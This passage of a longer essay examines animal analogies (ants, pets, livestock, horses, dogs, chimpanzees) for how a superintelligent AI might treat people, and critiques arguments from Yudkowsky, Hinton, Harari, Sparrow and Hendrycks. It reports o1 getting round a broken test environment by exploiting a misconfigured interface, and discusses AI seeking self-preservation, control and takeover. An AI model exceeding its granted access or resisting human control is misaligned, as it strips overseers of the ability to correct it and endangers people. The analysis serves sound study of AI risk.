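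The usual defence of trade is the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, also by Yudkowsky, gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
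|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each after trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Trading saves Freedonia an hour and Sylvania five hours, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs. If this carried over to AI, people would always have something to sell.

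The law of comparative advantage is correct, but it does not guarantee that the weaker party can live on what it earns. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the law identifies who should do which task to maximise output, and that the market price of labour may still be too low for people to get the resources they want. Suppose a robot could clean Grace's cafeteria for $2 a day. Nobody would then pay the ants more than $2, and they need $3 worth of sugar a day, so they would starve if they had no other source of food.

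The law of comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone. Freedonia could instead take Sylvania's land and use it to make hot dogs at Freedonia's speed. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlers in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but often found it more profitable to take their land.

Grace's argument still holds for the period when AI is powerful but needs people for some jobs. During that time, people might even bargain for a small share of the future, but they would need some way to make the AI keep its promise once it no longer needed them, and being able to talk to it would not be enough.

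### If ants gave the orders

Talking to a more intelligent party may be enough to strike a simple bargain with it, but telling it what to do is harder. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI and the ants for us. Conitzer assumes that the humans are obedient and asks what instructions the ants should have given, using seven short "memoirs" by humans who serve ants under different rules.

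In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease kills most of the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because nobody asked them to study the world. In the second, the humans have more freedom and a strong desire to kill anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to ant colonies for the pleasure of killing them. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

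The next three memoirs describe safer rules, which all fail in the same way:

- Humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but must help the ants only in the old ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it.
- Humans may only give the ants information. They can report where food is, but cannot explain infectious disease.
- Humans may act on their own knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest, but an antifungal drug is off limits, and many colonies collapse.

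In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the anthill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ants on one planet, and the ants never find out whether they would have liked to live on another. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what an ant with that understanding would want, since an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant.

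A much more intelligent party's best options may be ones the weaker party has no words for. Rules that the ants can understand exclude the antifungal drug, and rules loose enough to permit the drug may also permit the anteater farm. Grace's argument needs only deals simple enough for both sides to understand, so this problem does not refute it. The problem does suggest that talking to a superintelligence would not be enough to supervise it.

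The thought experiment is not evidence about how AI will behave, and Conitzer does not present it as such. He points out that ants did not create humans and could never have brought this situation about, whereas humans will create AI. He also considers whether people might be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough time and help, which is close to Vinding's view that people have already crossed the line into abstract thought. Conitzer is sceptical, because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after physicists developed it. The analogy fits best if some important options are completely beyond human understanding, since people are much better placed than his ants if those options are only difficult to understand.

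### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

One optimist about AI considers relations between species in general, to avoid depending on any single animal, and argues that species that could harm each other usually settle into one of three arrangements. The first is mutualism, in which both sides benefit. People could probably wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because they catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. The second is avoidance. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people can swim somewhere else more easily than they can exterminate jellyfish. The third is indifference, which is how people treat plankton.

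The optimist imagines bees in 10,000 BC writing worried papers about the growing power of humans. The bees would be right that there was some danger, but would overestimate it if they did not know how much people would come to value pollination. From cases like these, the optimist concludes that relations between species rarely end in catastrophe, and that there is no reason to expect relations between AI and people to be different.

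The first claim depends heavily on which species are counted. The optimist correctly points out that people avoid or ignore far more ocean species than all the mammal species they have ever met, but many of those ocean species are unharmed because people have never come near them. Suppose that people build on the habitats of 100 species and ruin 30 of those species. The base rate of ruin, meaning the share of species ruined, is 30 percent. Adding 9,900 species that people have never met lowers it to 0.3 percent, although nothing has changed for any animal. An AI that runs on power stations and factories on Earth would have plenty of contact with people, so the relevant figure is the 30 percent, which counts only species that people have come into contact with.

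The first claim also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The optimist means eradication or subjugation, so the deaths of vast numbers of mosquitoes are not a catastrophe for mosquitoes as a class. The optimist does not count domestication as a catastrophe in itself either, since a Bengal cat no longer has to spend its energy looking for food. Many people would not be reassured by a forecast in which mass killing counts as a peaceful outcome because others of the victims' kind survived. Beekeepers take honeybees' honey, replace it with cheap syrup and kill queens that do not perform, so honeybees have done well in terms of survival but badly in terms of control over their own lives.

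The optimist grants that indifference can be deadly. People felt no hostility towards most of the rainforest plants and animals whose habitats they destroyed. Similarly, an AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment would doom us, while an AI that wanted only to master the board game Go might never affect us. This is a fair description of the possibilities, but as with the apes, the result depends on what the AI wants, and we can't learn that by counting species.

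The second claim has a separate argument. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to eliminate people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. If people invented a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, they might still prefer to let each diver carry a small version for the occasional jellyfish that came too close. The optimist infers that greater ability by itself does not change the odds of catastrophe.

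That would follow only if all the options became easier to the same degree, and there is no reason to assume this. A more capable species can also affect more of its environment. People with stone tools could not flood a valley or clear a rainforest, so the animals living there were safe regardless of what people wanted. Much of the indifference counted as harmless is harmless because of limits on human power that a superintelligence might not share.

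### The mosquito that people have not removed

Human power has limits, even against species that people would like to destroy. A reader's comment in The Argument, an online magazine, gives the example of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. People strongly dislike it and would benefit from its extinction, but they are nowhere close to eradicating it. The reader also lists rats, pigeons and poison ivy.

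Like the leopards that chimpanzees do not control, these species are counterexamples to the rule that the smarter party always wins. But the mosquito is less reassuring as a comparison for people facing AI. Mosquitoes are hard to eliminate because they are tiny, breed quickly and live in countless puddles, whereas people are large, take many years to grow up and depend on farms, water supplies and power lines that are easy to find. People have also never put close to their full effort into removing the mosquito, and the same reader complains that people sabotage their own fight against viruses. A group of AIs that coordinated better might not have this weakness. And just as a householder can clear a bedroom of mosquitoes without making them extinct, an AI that wanted people out of the way would not need to kill all of them.

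### Whether an AI would want what we live on

Hawking warned only that an AI gathering resources could cause problems for the people it took them from. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, saying the most likely outcome is that a smarter-than-human AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

Schmidhuber answers that most of the resources are elsewhere. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he says that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and that AIs will realise this and expand into space. Yudkowsky uses nearly the same number to argue the opposite. He puts the Earth's share of sunlight at a little under half a billionth, and imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If the AI left a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth, it would lose only that share of the energy.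 But the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, when the luxury-goods billionaire had $170 billion, was about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it.

Yudkowsky is right about the narrow point he intends, which is that the size of the solar system does not protect us if the AI has no interest in our survival. An AI could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system. It would also start on Earth, where the nearest metals, factories and power stations are, even though space has more resources.

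People might attract more attention from an AI than ants do from us. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are we too confident about unaligned AGI killing off humanity?* notes that ants do not collect gold. If every nest sat on a pile of it, people would seek out and destroy the nests. Humans control things that an AI would want, such as chip factories and supply chains. They could also build a second superintelligence to compete with the first, while ants cannot threaten us in a similar way.

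The weakest step is the assumption that an AI would want so much energy. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would not need to enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent, and cites a test of hacking skill given to OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a piece of software and steal a secret text, but the software failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the software that printed out the text. This shows persistence on an assigned task, but the task ended once o1 had the text, so it doesn't show that an AI would want unlimited energy.

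His argument from competition between companies is better. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would regard it as a failure and build another. So it is not enough for one AI to have modest wants. Every powerful AI would have to, and that is doubtful when companies can make more money by building more ambitious ones, although other AIs or people might still stop those.

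If an AI did want people to survive, keeping them alive would take only a small share of its resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take much more, because crops waste most of the light that falls on them, but a superintelligence with the resources of a solar system could easily supply it.

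## Pets, livestock and working horses: animals kept because they are wanted or useful

A superintelligence could easily keep people alive, but it would need a reason to do so. Pets, livestock and working horses show what can happen when the stronger party wants the weaker one around. A different factor explains each case: owners are fond of their pets, farmers use their livestock, and people stopped needing most of their horses once they had engines.

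### Pets and the hope of a kind owner

Steve Wozniak changed his mind about the pet comparison within a few months. According to the security company Sophos, he told an Australian newspaper early in 2015 that computers would take over and "get rid of the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently. Imagining himself as a pet had made him decide to treat his own dog very well. By June he was more optimistic, and he told a conference in Texas that robots would one day treat people much as people treat dogs, and that this would be good for us.

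*Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports Wozniak's reasons. He thought robots would not be able to take over for hundreds of years, and that by then they would be intelligent enough to know they had to preserve nature, which includes people. He also expected them to help us because we were the "gods originally", presumably meaning that we made them.

Neither reason has much to do with dogs, since people don't keep dogs to preserve nature and dogs did not create people. The reasons are also weak on their own. People know that they depend on nature for food and clean water, yet they have cleared much of it, and a machine that runs on electricity would depend on it less. A creation has reason to be kind to its creator only if it already feels something like gratitude, and Wozniak needed to show that an AI would.

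Elon Musk used the same animal as a warning. He said on the StarTalk podcast that a superintelligence that rapidly improved itself might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that "We'll be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky." Snyder's version says only that Musk warns robots will treat humans like pet Labradors. It omits "if we're lucky", which is also often left out of the line attributed to Minsky. In the full quote, life as a pet is the best Musk hopes for, whereas Wozniak in June considered it the likely outcome.

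Anyone who expects AI to keep humans as pets should be able to explain where its affection for us would come from. Dogs lived alongside people for thousands of years and helped them hunt and guard their homes, and people bred the dogs they liked. People also evolved a tenderness towards the young for raising children, and they extend it to puppies. AI shares none of this history. Developers might produce a similar affection by training, but the evidence for it would have to come from the training rather than from our history with dogs.

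One reader of the Sophos article joked that robots would never keep people as pets because we are not nice enough. People keep only a few species as pets and treat many others as pests, so even an AI that liked having companions might not choose us.

Human affection could carry over more directly if the AI began as a human mind. In *On Homo Deus*, a review of Harari's book *Homo Deus*, the economist Robin Hanson raises the possibility of "ems", computer emulations of human brains. He thinks machine minds smarter than us may be conscious and keep many human values, at least for an important period. An emulated dog lover would presumably still love dogs. This is a better reason to expect care than the dog comparison, but it applies only to AI made by copying brains, and today's language models are not made that way.

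### What a kind owner can still do

Suppose that the affection is real and the AI treats us as well as the best owner treats a dog. Sparrow argues that we would still be slaves. He bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's "republican" theory of freedom, which has to do with citizens and rulers rather than any modern party. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that:

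1. it is able to interfere with the other's choices,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. those choices are otherwise open to the other party.

Interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can interfere or not as it pleases, without having to consider the interests or opinions of those affected. A tax law interferes with people's choices, but it does not necessarily dominate them if they can challenge the law and vote out the government that passed it.

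A dog with the run of the house meets all three conditions. Its owner can lock the door tomorrow, move to a flat without a garden or give the dog away. A kind owner will do none of this without good reason, but the definition concerns what the owner is able to do. The dog can therefore have an excellent life and no freedom. Under the more familiar idea of "negative liberty", by contrast, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. Sparrow suspects that this idea's popularity helps explain why AI researchers worry so much about making AI friendly and so little about how much power it would have.

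Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly AI might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when this was in our interests, but then it would be a benevolent dictator, and people would be free only for as long as it liked. It might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he adds that citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

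The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that would never want to act against us. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but answers that the AI could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would still depend on its wishes. Human freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against our interests, perhaps because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also points out that permanently fixing its motives would lock in any mistake in its idea of what is good for us.

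If we accept Pettit's definition, the argument is sound and hardly depends on the comparison with dogs, because any party that much more powerful than us would dominate us however well it treated us. Wozniak and Sparrow differ mainly because Wozniak judges the future by the welfare of individuals, while Sparrow judges it by their control over their own lives. Sparrow even allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise this as a threat rather than a promise.

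Domination could also make people's lives worse in a way that does not affect dogs. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free from domination if they can look each other in the eye without having to grovel. Sparrow expects that people who knew they survived only as long as an AI allowed it would try to keep it happy and would find it hard to make plans. Dogs also try to please their owners, but they presumably don't worry about whether their owners will still want them next year. The welfare of well-kept dogs is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to the welfare of well-kept people.

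### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare AI to a mother and people to her baby, rather than use an animal analogy. In a Las Vegas talk in August 2025, reported in Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Hinton argued that any intelligent AI that pursues goals will soon aim to stay alive and gain more control, so people should not count on dominating it. He said that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In this comparison, the baby has control because of the mother's instinct to protect her child.

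Hinton offers the comparison with a mother as a goal for developers. Wozniak's comparison with a pet dog was a forecast, and it fails if AI turns out not to be fond of us. Hinton agrees that AI may not be fond of us and wants developers to change that, so his proposal can stand even if today's AI is nothing like a mother. The questions are whether developers could make AI like a mother, whether it would stay that way and whether we would want the result.

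He has repeated the proposal several times since, most recently in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in the Canary Islands. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts the motherly AI he proposes with an obedient assistant. Fabbretti (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* that Hinton wants AI to care about people even more than about itself and says almost nobody is working on the problem.

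Some critics deny that a machine can care at all. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran adds that a machine that only simulates caring might stop when its incentives change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports a stronger view from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks that language models are "interactive fiction" and that their makers are not creating beings of any kind. But a machine that felt nothing would keep people just as safe if it reliably protected them. The more important part of the objection is that the protection might be unreliable, and a biological basis does not guarantee reliability either, since some human mothers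 neglect their children.

Boran also calls the proposal sexist, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, and notes that the idea of a maternal instinct is disputed. Changing "mother" to "parent" would answer the first objection without changing Hinton's argument much. The second is more serious, because if good mothering depends on what a woman has learned, her circumstances and help from others, developers can't simply copy an instinct. Mothers also care mostly for their own children. Hinton needs an AI that would care about eight billion people who are not its offspring, and the mother-and-baby case is not an example of that.

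#### How much control a baby has

A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives, so it is a stretch to say that it controls her. Hinton has said he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". He means this as a recommendation, but someone you cannot dismiss, and who can overrule you for your own good, has the kind of power Pettit's definition describes. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

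Unlike pet owners, parents usually try to make themselves unnecessary. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for themselves. Rousse also discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry about a distorted form of care that would spoil people and make them passive. Stuart Russell has pictured a possible result, in which people are "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" and no longer know how to maintain their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they would also lose the habit of caring about things and taking responsibility for them.

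On Rousse's account, an AI could be kind and still be a bad parent, because ethical care has to respect autonomy and avoid domination. This requirement would answer part of Sparrow's complaint. But a child escapes its parents' power by growing up to be roughly their equal. People may never become the equals of a superintelligence, however well it raises them, and in that case they would always remain under its power.

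#### Whether the care would last

An advanced AI might be able to rewrite its own code, which a mother cannot do with her brain. In 2025 Hinton answered that most caring AIs would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. This is reasonable, since an AI that cares about people will judge changes to itself partly by their effect on people, and so will avoid changes that would make it dangerous. But the argument covers only deliberate changes, not care that fades by accident as the AI learns, and "most" leaves room for a few AIs that do drop the instinct. Hinton seems to regard the matter as open. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that at Starmus he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective drive that would last once it could modify its own code.

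*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies this problem in a very small artificial world. The AI is at first the child, and a "mother" network teaches it to look after others and then leaves. In one experiment, people become thirsty and ask for water, and the child network must choose between helping them in time and continuing a task of its own that earns it a reward. The water is sometimes poisoned, and then the network has to replace it first.

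Balogh proves that if neither the network's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to the thirsty people, it learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. Somebody therefore has to build care for those people into the network, because it will not appear as a by-product of pursuing something else.

The form of the care also matters. In a simplified example using some of Balogh's numbers, the network multiplies the value of each action by a score for how acceptable it is. Bringing clean water has a value of 3 and a score of 1, which gives 3. Ignoring the request has a score of 0.2, so the network ignores it once its own task is worth more than 15. A large enough reward can always outweigh care of this kind. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the network chooses, so no reward can make the network choose them. Networks with this protection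 caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even though they kept learning after the mother had left.

The result supports Hinton's hope that care can survive further learning, but only under conditions that a superintelligence might not meet. The guarantee holds while the veto and the rule for accepting updates remain protected from the network. Hinton worries about whether the network would choose to keep them, and Balogh has no general result on that question.

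Commercial pressure is another obstacle. Hinton argues that human evolution favoured loyalty to one's own group and nastiness to others because groups were competing to survive. Companies are now competing to make the most capable AI, and he sees no reason why this should produce kind ones. The comparison is loose, since a company can deliberately train for kindness and evolution has no such intentions. But the company has to be willing to pay for that training, and customers can judge an AI's ability much more easily than whether it cares about them.

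### Livestock and what people could yield

People who expect AI to want something from us without caring how we feel compare us to farm animals. Harari is the best-known advocate of this comparison. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he suggests that anyone curious about how "super-intelligent cyborgs" might treat ordinary humans start with how humans treat their less intelligent animal cousins. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, but considers it the best one we can observe rather than imagine. A reviewer of *Homo Deus*, in the Financial Times' *Planet of the Apps* (2016), asked whether computers will treat us tomorrow as we treat chickens today. The question is uncomfortable because chickens are a great success by numbers, with billions alive, yet many live in conditions that nobody would choose.

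The stronger party in Harari's comparison is sometimes a machine and sometimes an enhanced human. The entrepreneur Derek Sivers, in his notes on the book, describes the claim as being about "superhumans and humans". Superhumans descended from us would probably inherit many human appetites and habits, including the habit of ignoring suffering they benefit from. How people have treated pigs is therefore fairly good evidence about how superhumans would treat humans, but much weaker evidence about a machine, which has no appetite for meat.

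For the livestock comparison to work as a forecast, people have to yield something that the AI wants and cannot get more cheaply in another way. Farmers raise chickens because chickens turn grain into meat and eggs at a price that shoppers will pay. The most obvious products that people could offer an AI do badly on this test:

- **Food.** As Butler noted, machines cannot eat us.
- **Energy.** A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food. With skin at 34 °C and a room at 20 °C, the laws of thermodynamics allow an engine to turn at most 1 − 293/307, or about 4.6 percent, of that heat into useful work. That is less than 5 watts, and burning the food in a power station would yield several times as much.
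- **Labour.** As with trade, people have work to offer only until machines can do it for less.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the general version of this objection in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page on their book's website. They argue that an AI will always have a more efficient use for the matter and energy in our bodies. If they are right, an AI has no more reason to farm people than a modern transport company has to breed carthorses.

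An AI might still keep people if it wanted something that only they could supply. A general desire for resources would not be enough. An AI that wanted to study human beings would need some of them, and would treat them more like laboratory animals than like cattle. An AI whose training had left it wanting approval from people, and from nothing else, might keep large numbers of them in whatever condition produced the most approval. Human farms are therefore possible, but anyone who predicts them has to specify what the AI would want from people that it could not get elsewhere.

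Harari also uses farm animals to make a moral point that does not depend on what the animals produce. The blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he suggests that people are taking more interest in "so-called lower life forms" now because "we are about to become one". He then asks whether we should value computer programs above humans if the programs become more intelligent and powerful than us. If the answer is no, superior intelligence does not entitle people to treat pigs as they do.

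A reviewer replied in spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016) that human life is worth more than a pig's because people, unlike pigs, can think abstractly and imagine their goals before they act, not because people have more power. This may justify valuing people above pigs, and it would still hold after machines had overtaken us. But it would protect us only if the machines agreed. People drew the line at abstract thought, which they happen to be good at, and a superintelligence might likewise draw it at something that it was good at and we were not.

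### Horses and the end of usefulness

Working horses provided something people wanted very much, and then people found a cheaper way to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from a peak around 1910. They do not name a country or cite any statistics, so the figure is best treated as approximate. They argue that a similar collapse in the human population would be the worst event in our history. An 80 percent fall from today's eight billion people would leave about 1.6 billion.

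They also think horses could have fared worse. Horses remained useful for some farm work and for sport, and cars do not replace everything people like about a horse. If somebody had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper to keep, more fun to ride and more affectionate than a real one, even fewer real horses would be left. The same problem applies to the hope that an AI would keep humans as pets. An AI that wanted pleasant company in general could design better company than us, so we would be safe only if it cared about human beings in particular.

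The fall in numbers does not show what happened to individual horses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "a massive upsurge in death", but a population can also shrink because owners stop breeding. If one horse in twenty dies each year and no foals are born, a fifth of the herd remains after about 31 years, even if nobody kills any. The equivalent for people would be several decades of very low birth rates, which is a different future from mass slaughter even if the final number is the same. To use horses as evidence about killing, we would need to know how many went to slaughter early.

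Yudkowsky and Soares note that some horses survived because they stayed useful and others because their owners loved them. They infer that people will survive alongside a superintelligence only if they stay useful to it or it cares about them. They expect an AI always to have a more efficient option than using us, which leaves only care, and they think even a small amount of care is unlikely if companies race to build superintelligence.

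The argument rightly exposes the common mistake of citing the remaining horses without explaining why they survived. But its list of conditions for survival is incomplete. Ants and malaria mosquitoes survive even though people neither use nor love them. People might likewise survive because an AI was busy elsewhere, or because other AIs or human institutions prevented it from harming them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to take the Earth's resources, and they may well be right, but the fate of horses is not evidence for that claim about an AI's goals and power. Without that claim, the fate of horses shows only what happens to those who need an owner to feed them.

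### The horse as a worker

When economists compare people with horses, they usually mean that workers could lose their jobs to machines that other people own. In Leontief's version, workers are the horses, machines are the tractors, and employers are the farmers who decide which to use. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to describe people losing control to AI. In their version, AI is the farmer, and the tractor is whatever technology the AI would use instead of us.

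The most natural reply to the horse comparison is that horses owned nothing and could not vote, whereas people can own shares in the companies that replace them and elect governments that tax those companies. A farmer did not go hungry when a tractor replaced the horses, because the farmer owned the tractor. If people as a group are more like the farmer than the horses, cheap machine labour could make them richer even if their own work became worthless.

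Harari doubts that political rights would last. In *Homo Deus* (Harari and Myers, 2017), the transcript of a talk in New York, he argues that twentieth-century states, even Hitler's and Stalin's, built schools and hospitals for the masses because they needed soldiers and workers. Armies already rely more on drones and small professional forces than on millions of recruits. If the economy goes the same way, he expects a large "useless class" with no economic or military value and "therefore, also no political power". In a passage of his book that appears in The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all*, he adds that some elites may see no point in paying for the health of "masses of useless poor people".

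His claim is too strong. Most pensioners are no longer soldiers or workers, yet in many countries they vote in large numbers and receive expensive care. Harari himself thinks Swedes would probably be fine, because Sweden has a tradition of public welfare and its government would tax the companies that profited. He is much more worried about Bangladesh, whose textile workers could lose their jobs to machines in California that their own government cannot tax. A population can therefore be well looked after without being useful, but this depends on other people who feel some obligation and have the money to act on it.

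Harari is more persuasive about what happens if those people change their minds. Rulers have often had to listen to the public because they needed its taxes and conscripts, and because soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. He warns that algorithmic surveillance makes it much easier to control a restive population with fewer soldiers. People who are no longer needed may then still have the vote but little means of defending it.

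Votes and shares offer some protection against unemployment as long as human courts and governments can enforce them. An AI takeover would remove that protection. Shares would be worth only what the AI chose to pay on them, and people would again depend on being useful or wanted, much as horses did. The argument from votes and property is therefore a good reply to Leontief but a poor one to Yudkowsky and Soares, unless people use their votes to prevent a takeover.

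## AI as the animal: dogs that people bred and chimpanzees that people raised

One way to prevent a takeover is to build AI that would not attempt one. Animals never had that option, since apes did not build humans and horses did not design the tractor. Many people therefore reject the comparisons with apes and horses outright. They argue that people make AI, so people belong in the place of the breeder or trainer and the AI belongs in the place of the animal.

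The usual reply is that developers train AI systems, whereas programmers write each line of ordinary software for a purpose. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gives the example of Google Maps, whose makers thought about what it should look like and then wrote code to match. A language model starts out as an enormous set of numbers that do nothing useful. Developers choose the training material and a way of scoring the model's output, and an algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to raise the score. The resulting system scores well, but nobody wrote its goals by hand or can simply read them off afterwards.

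The reply is right about goals, but the ape comparison still fails. Developers have a lot of influence over a model because they choose what to reward, and they can also test the finished model, retrain it or delete it. Apes had no say in which of our ancestors had children. Developers are more like dog breeders, who shaped their animals' temperament for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

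### The baby chimpanzee and the golden retriever

In a podcast interview, Cotra repeated a comparison she had heard on a show about art, that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. On this view, the animal may be cute and charming, but it is fundamentally alien, and it could tear off your face when it grows up, however well you raise it. Matthew Barnett, who objects to basing forecasts on analogies, asked why Cotra had picked a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered equally valid. He accepts that the chimpanzee example shows that misalignment is possible, but he sees no reason to think it is a better model of AI than the golden retriever.

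One defence of the chimpanzee analogy is that it corrects an assumption common among people who think of AI as a child, that kind treatment will make it good. A hand-reared chimpanzee shows that upbringing may not be enough. Barnett agrees that appearances can deceive, but asks what evidence there is that they do in the case of AI.

Two facts about an animal would justify comparing AI to it. The first is how its dispositions were selected. A chimpanzee inherits a temperament that evolved in the wild, and a loving home does not change what it inherited, whereas breeders chose the retriever's ancestors partly for good temper. The second is whether its keepers can still restrain it once it has grown up. Most adults can hold a retriever on a lead, but nobody can hold an angry chimpanzee. Two other animals, both from *The Selfish Machine* by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich,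 show that these two facts do not always go together.

| Animal | Who selected its temperament | Can a keeper restrain it when grown? |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | Breeders, who wanted friendly dogs | Usually |
| House cat | Mostly nobody, since most cats choose their own mates | Yes |
| American Bully XL | Breeders, who selected for aggression | Not always |
| Chimpanzee | Nobody | No |

Today's AI models are closest to the retriever, since developers select how they behave and can switch them off. A superintelligence might combine the retriever's breeding with the chimpanzee's strength, and no animal in the table has both. Dog breeding relied on people being able to control the dogs. When a dog bit someone, its owners could kill it or stop it from breeding, and friendly dogs are the result of many such corrections over a very long time. If its makers could not stop the first badly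 bred superintelligence, they could not make the later corrections.

### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks that selection will work against us well before that. In a 2023 paper that Boudry and Friederich set out in order to criticise it, he argues that AI systems already undergo natural selection. He uses a definition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

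1. **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. **Differential fitness.** Some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
3. **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect how many descendants they leave.

The three conditions for natural selection don't require DNA. Companies offer many different AI models, customers keep using some and abandon others, and each new version inherits much from the previous one. Hendrycks concludes that AI meets all three.

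Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness. An animal that protects itself and grabs resources tends to leave more descendants, while altruism evolves mainly towards relatives or those likely to return the favour. He doubts that either exception would protect people from AIs that surpassed them at everything. He expects competition between companies and between countries to push people to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, which will "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". AI generations could also be much shorter than those of any virus, so people might have little time to react.

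Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary in temperament and pass it on to their puppies, and owners decide which dogs breed. Dogs became meek because those that attacked people were likely to die without offspring. The conditions only require that some variants reproduce more than others, whether or not anyone chooses which ones do.

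Whether selection is blind or guided makes a large difference to the outcome. In *blind* selection, a trait spreads because its carriers leave more descendants, regardless of what anyone prefers. In *guided* selection, it spreads because someone with a purpose prefers it. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with guided selection by breeders, then discussed owners who kept their best animals without trying to change the breed, and finally turned to nature, where nobody chooses. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI undergoes it, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

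That criticism succeeds against the argument as Hendrycks states it, but it does not show that AI will be safe, and Boudry and Friederich say so. They use "domesticated" to mean only that people control which systems are reproduced. AIs that an army selected for lethality would be domesticated in this sense, just as dogs that people breed to be vicious are.

Even successful breeding does not remove all of an animal's wild instincts. In his summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry observes that sheep and pigs still struggle when people try to slaughter them, after thousands of years of domestication. He suggests that AI developers aim for something like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten. Such an AI would not mind being switched off. Developers have one advantage over farmers, since their models did not inherit a survival instinct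 from a wild ancestor. But language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who wanted to stay alive, so they may have acquired some of that instinct from the text.

#### Breeders with rivals

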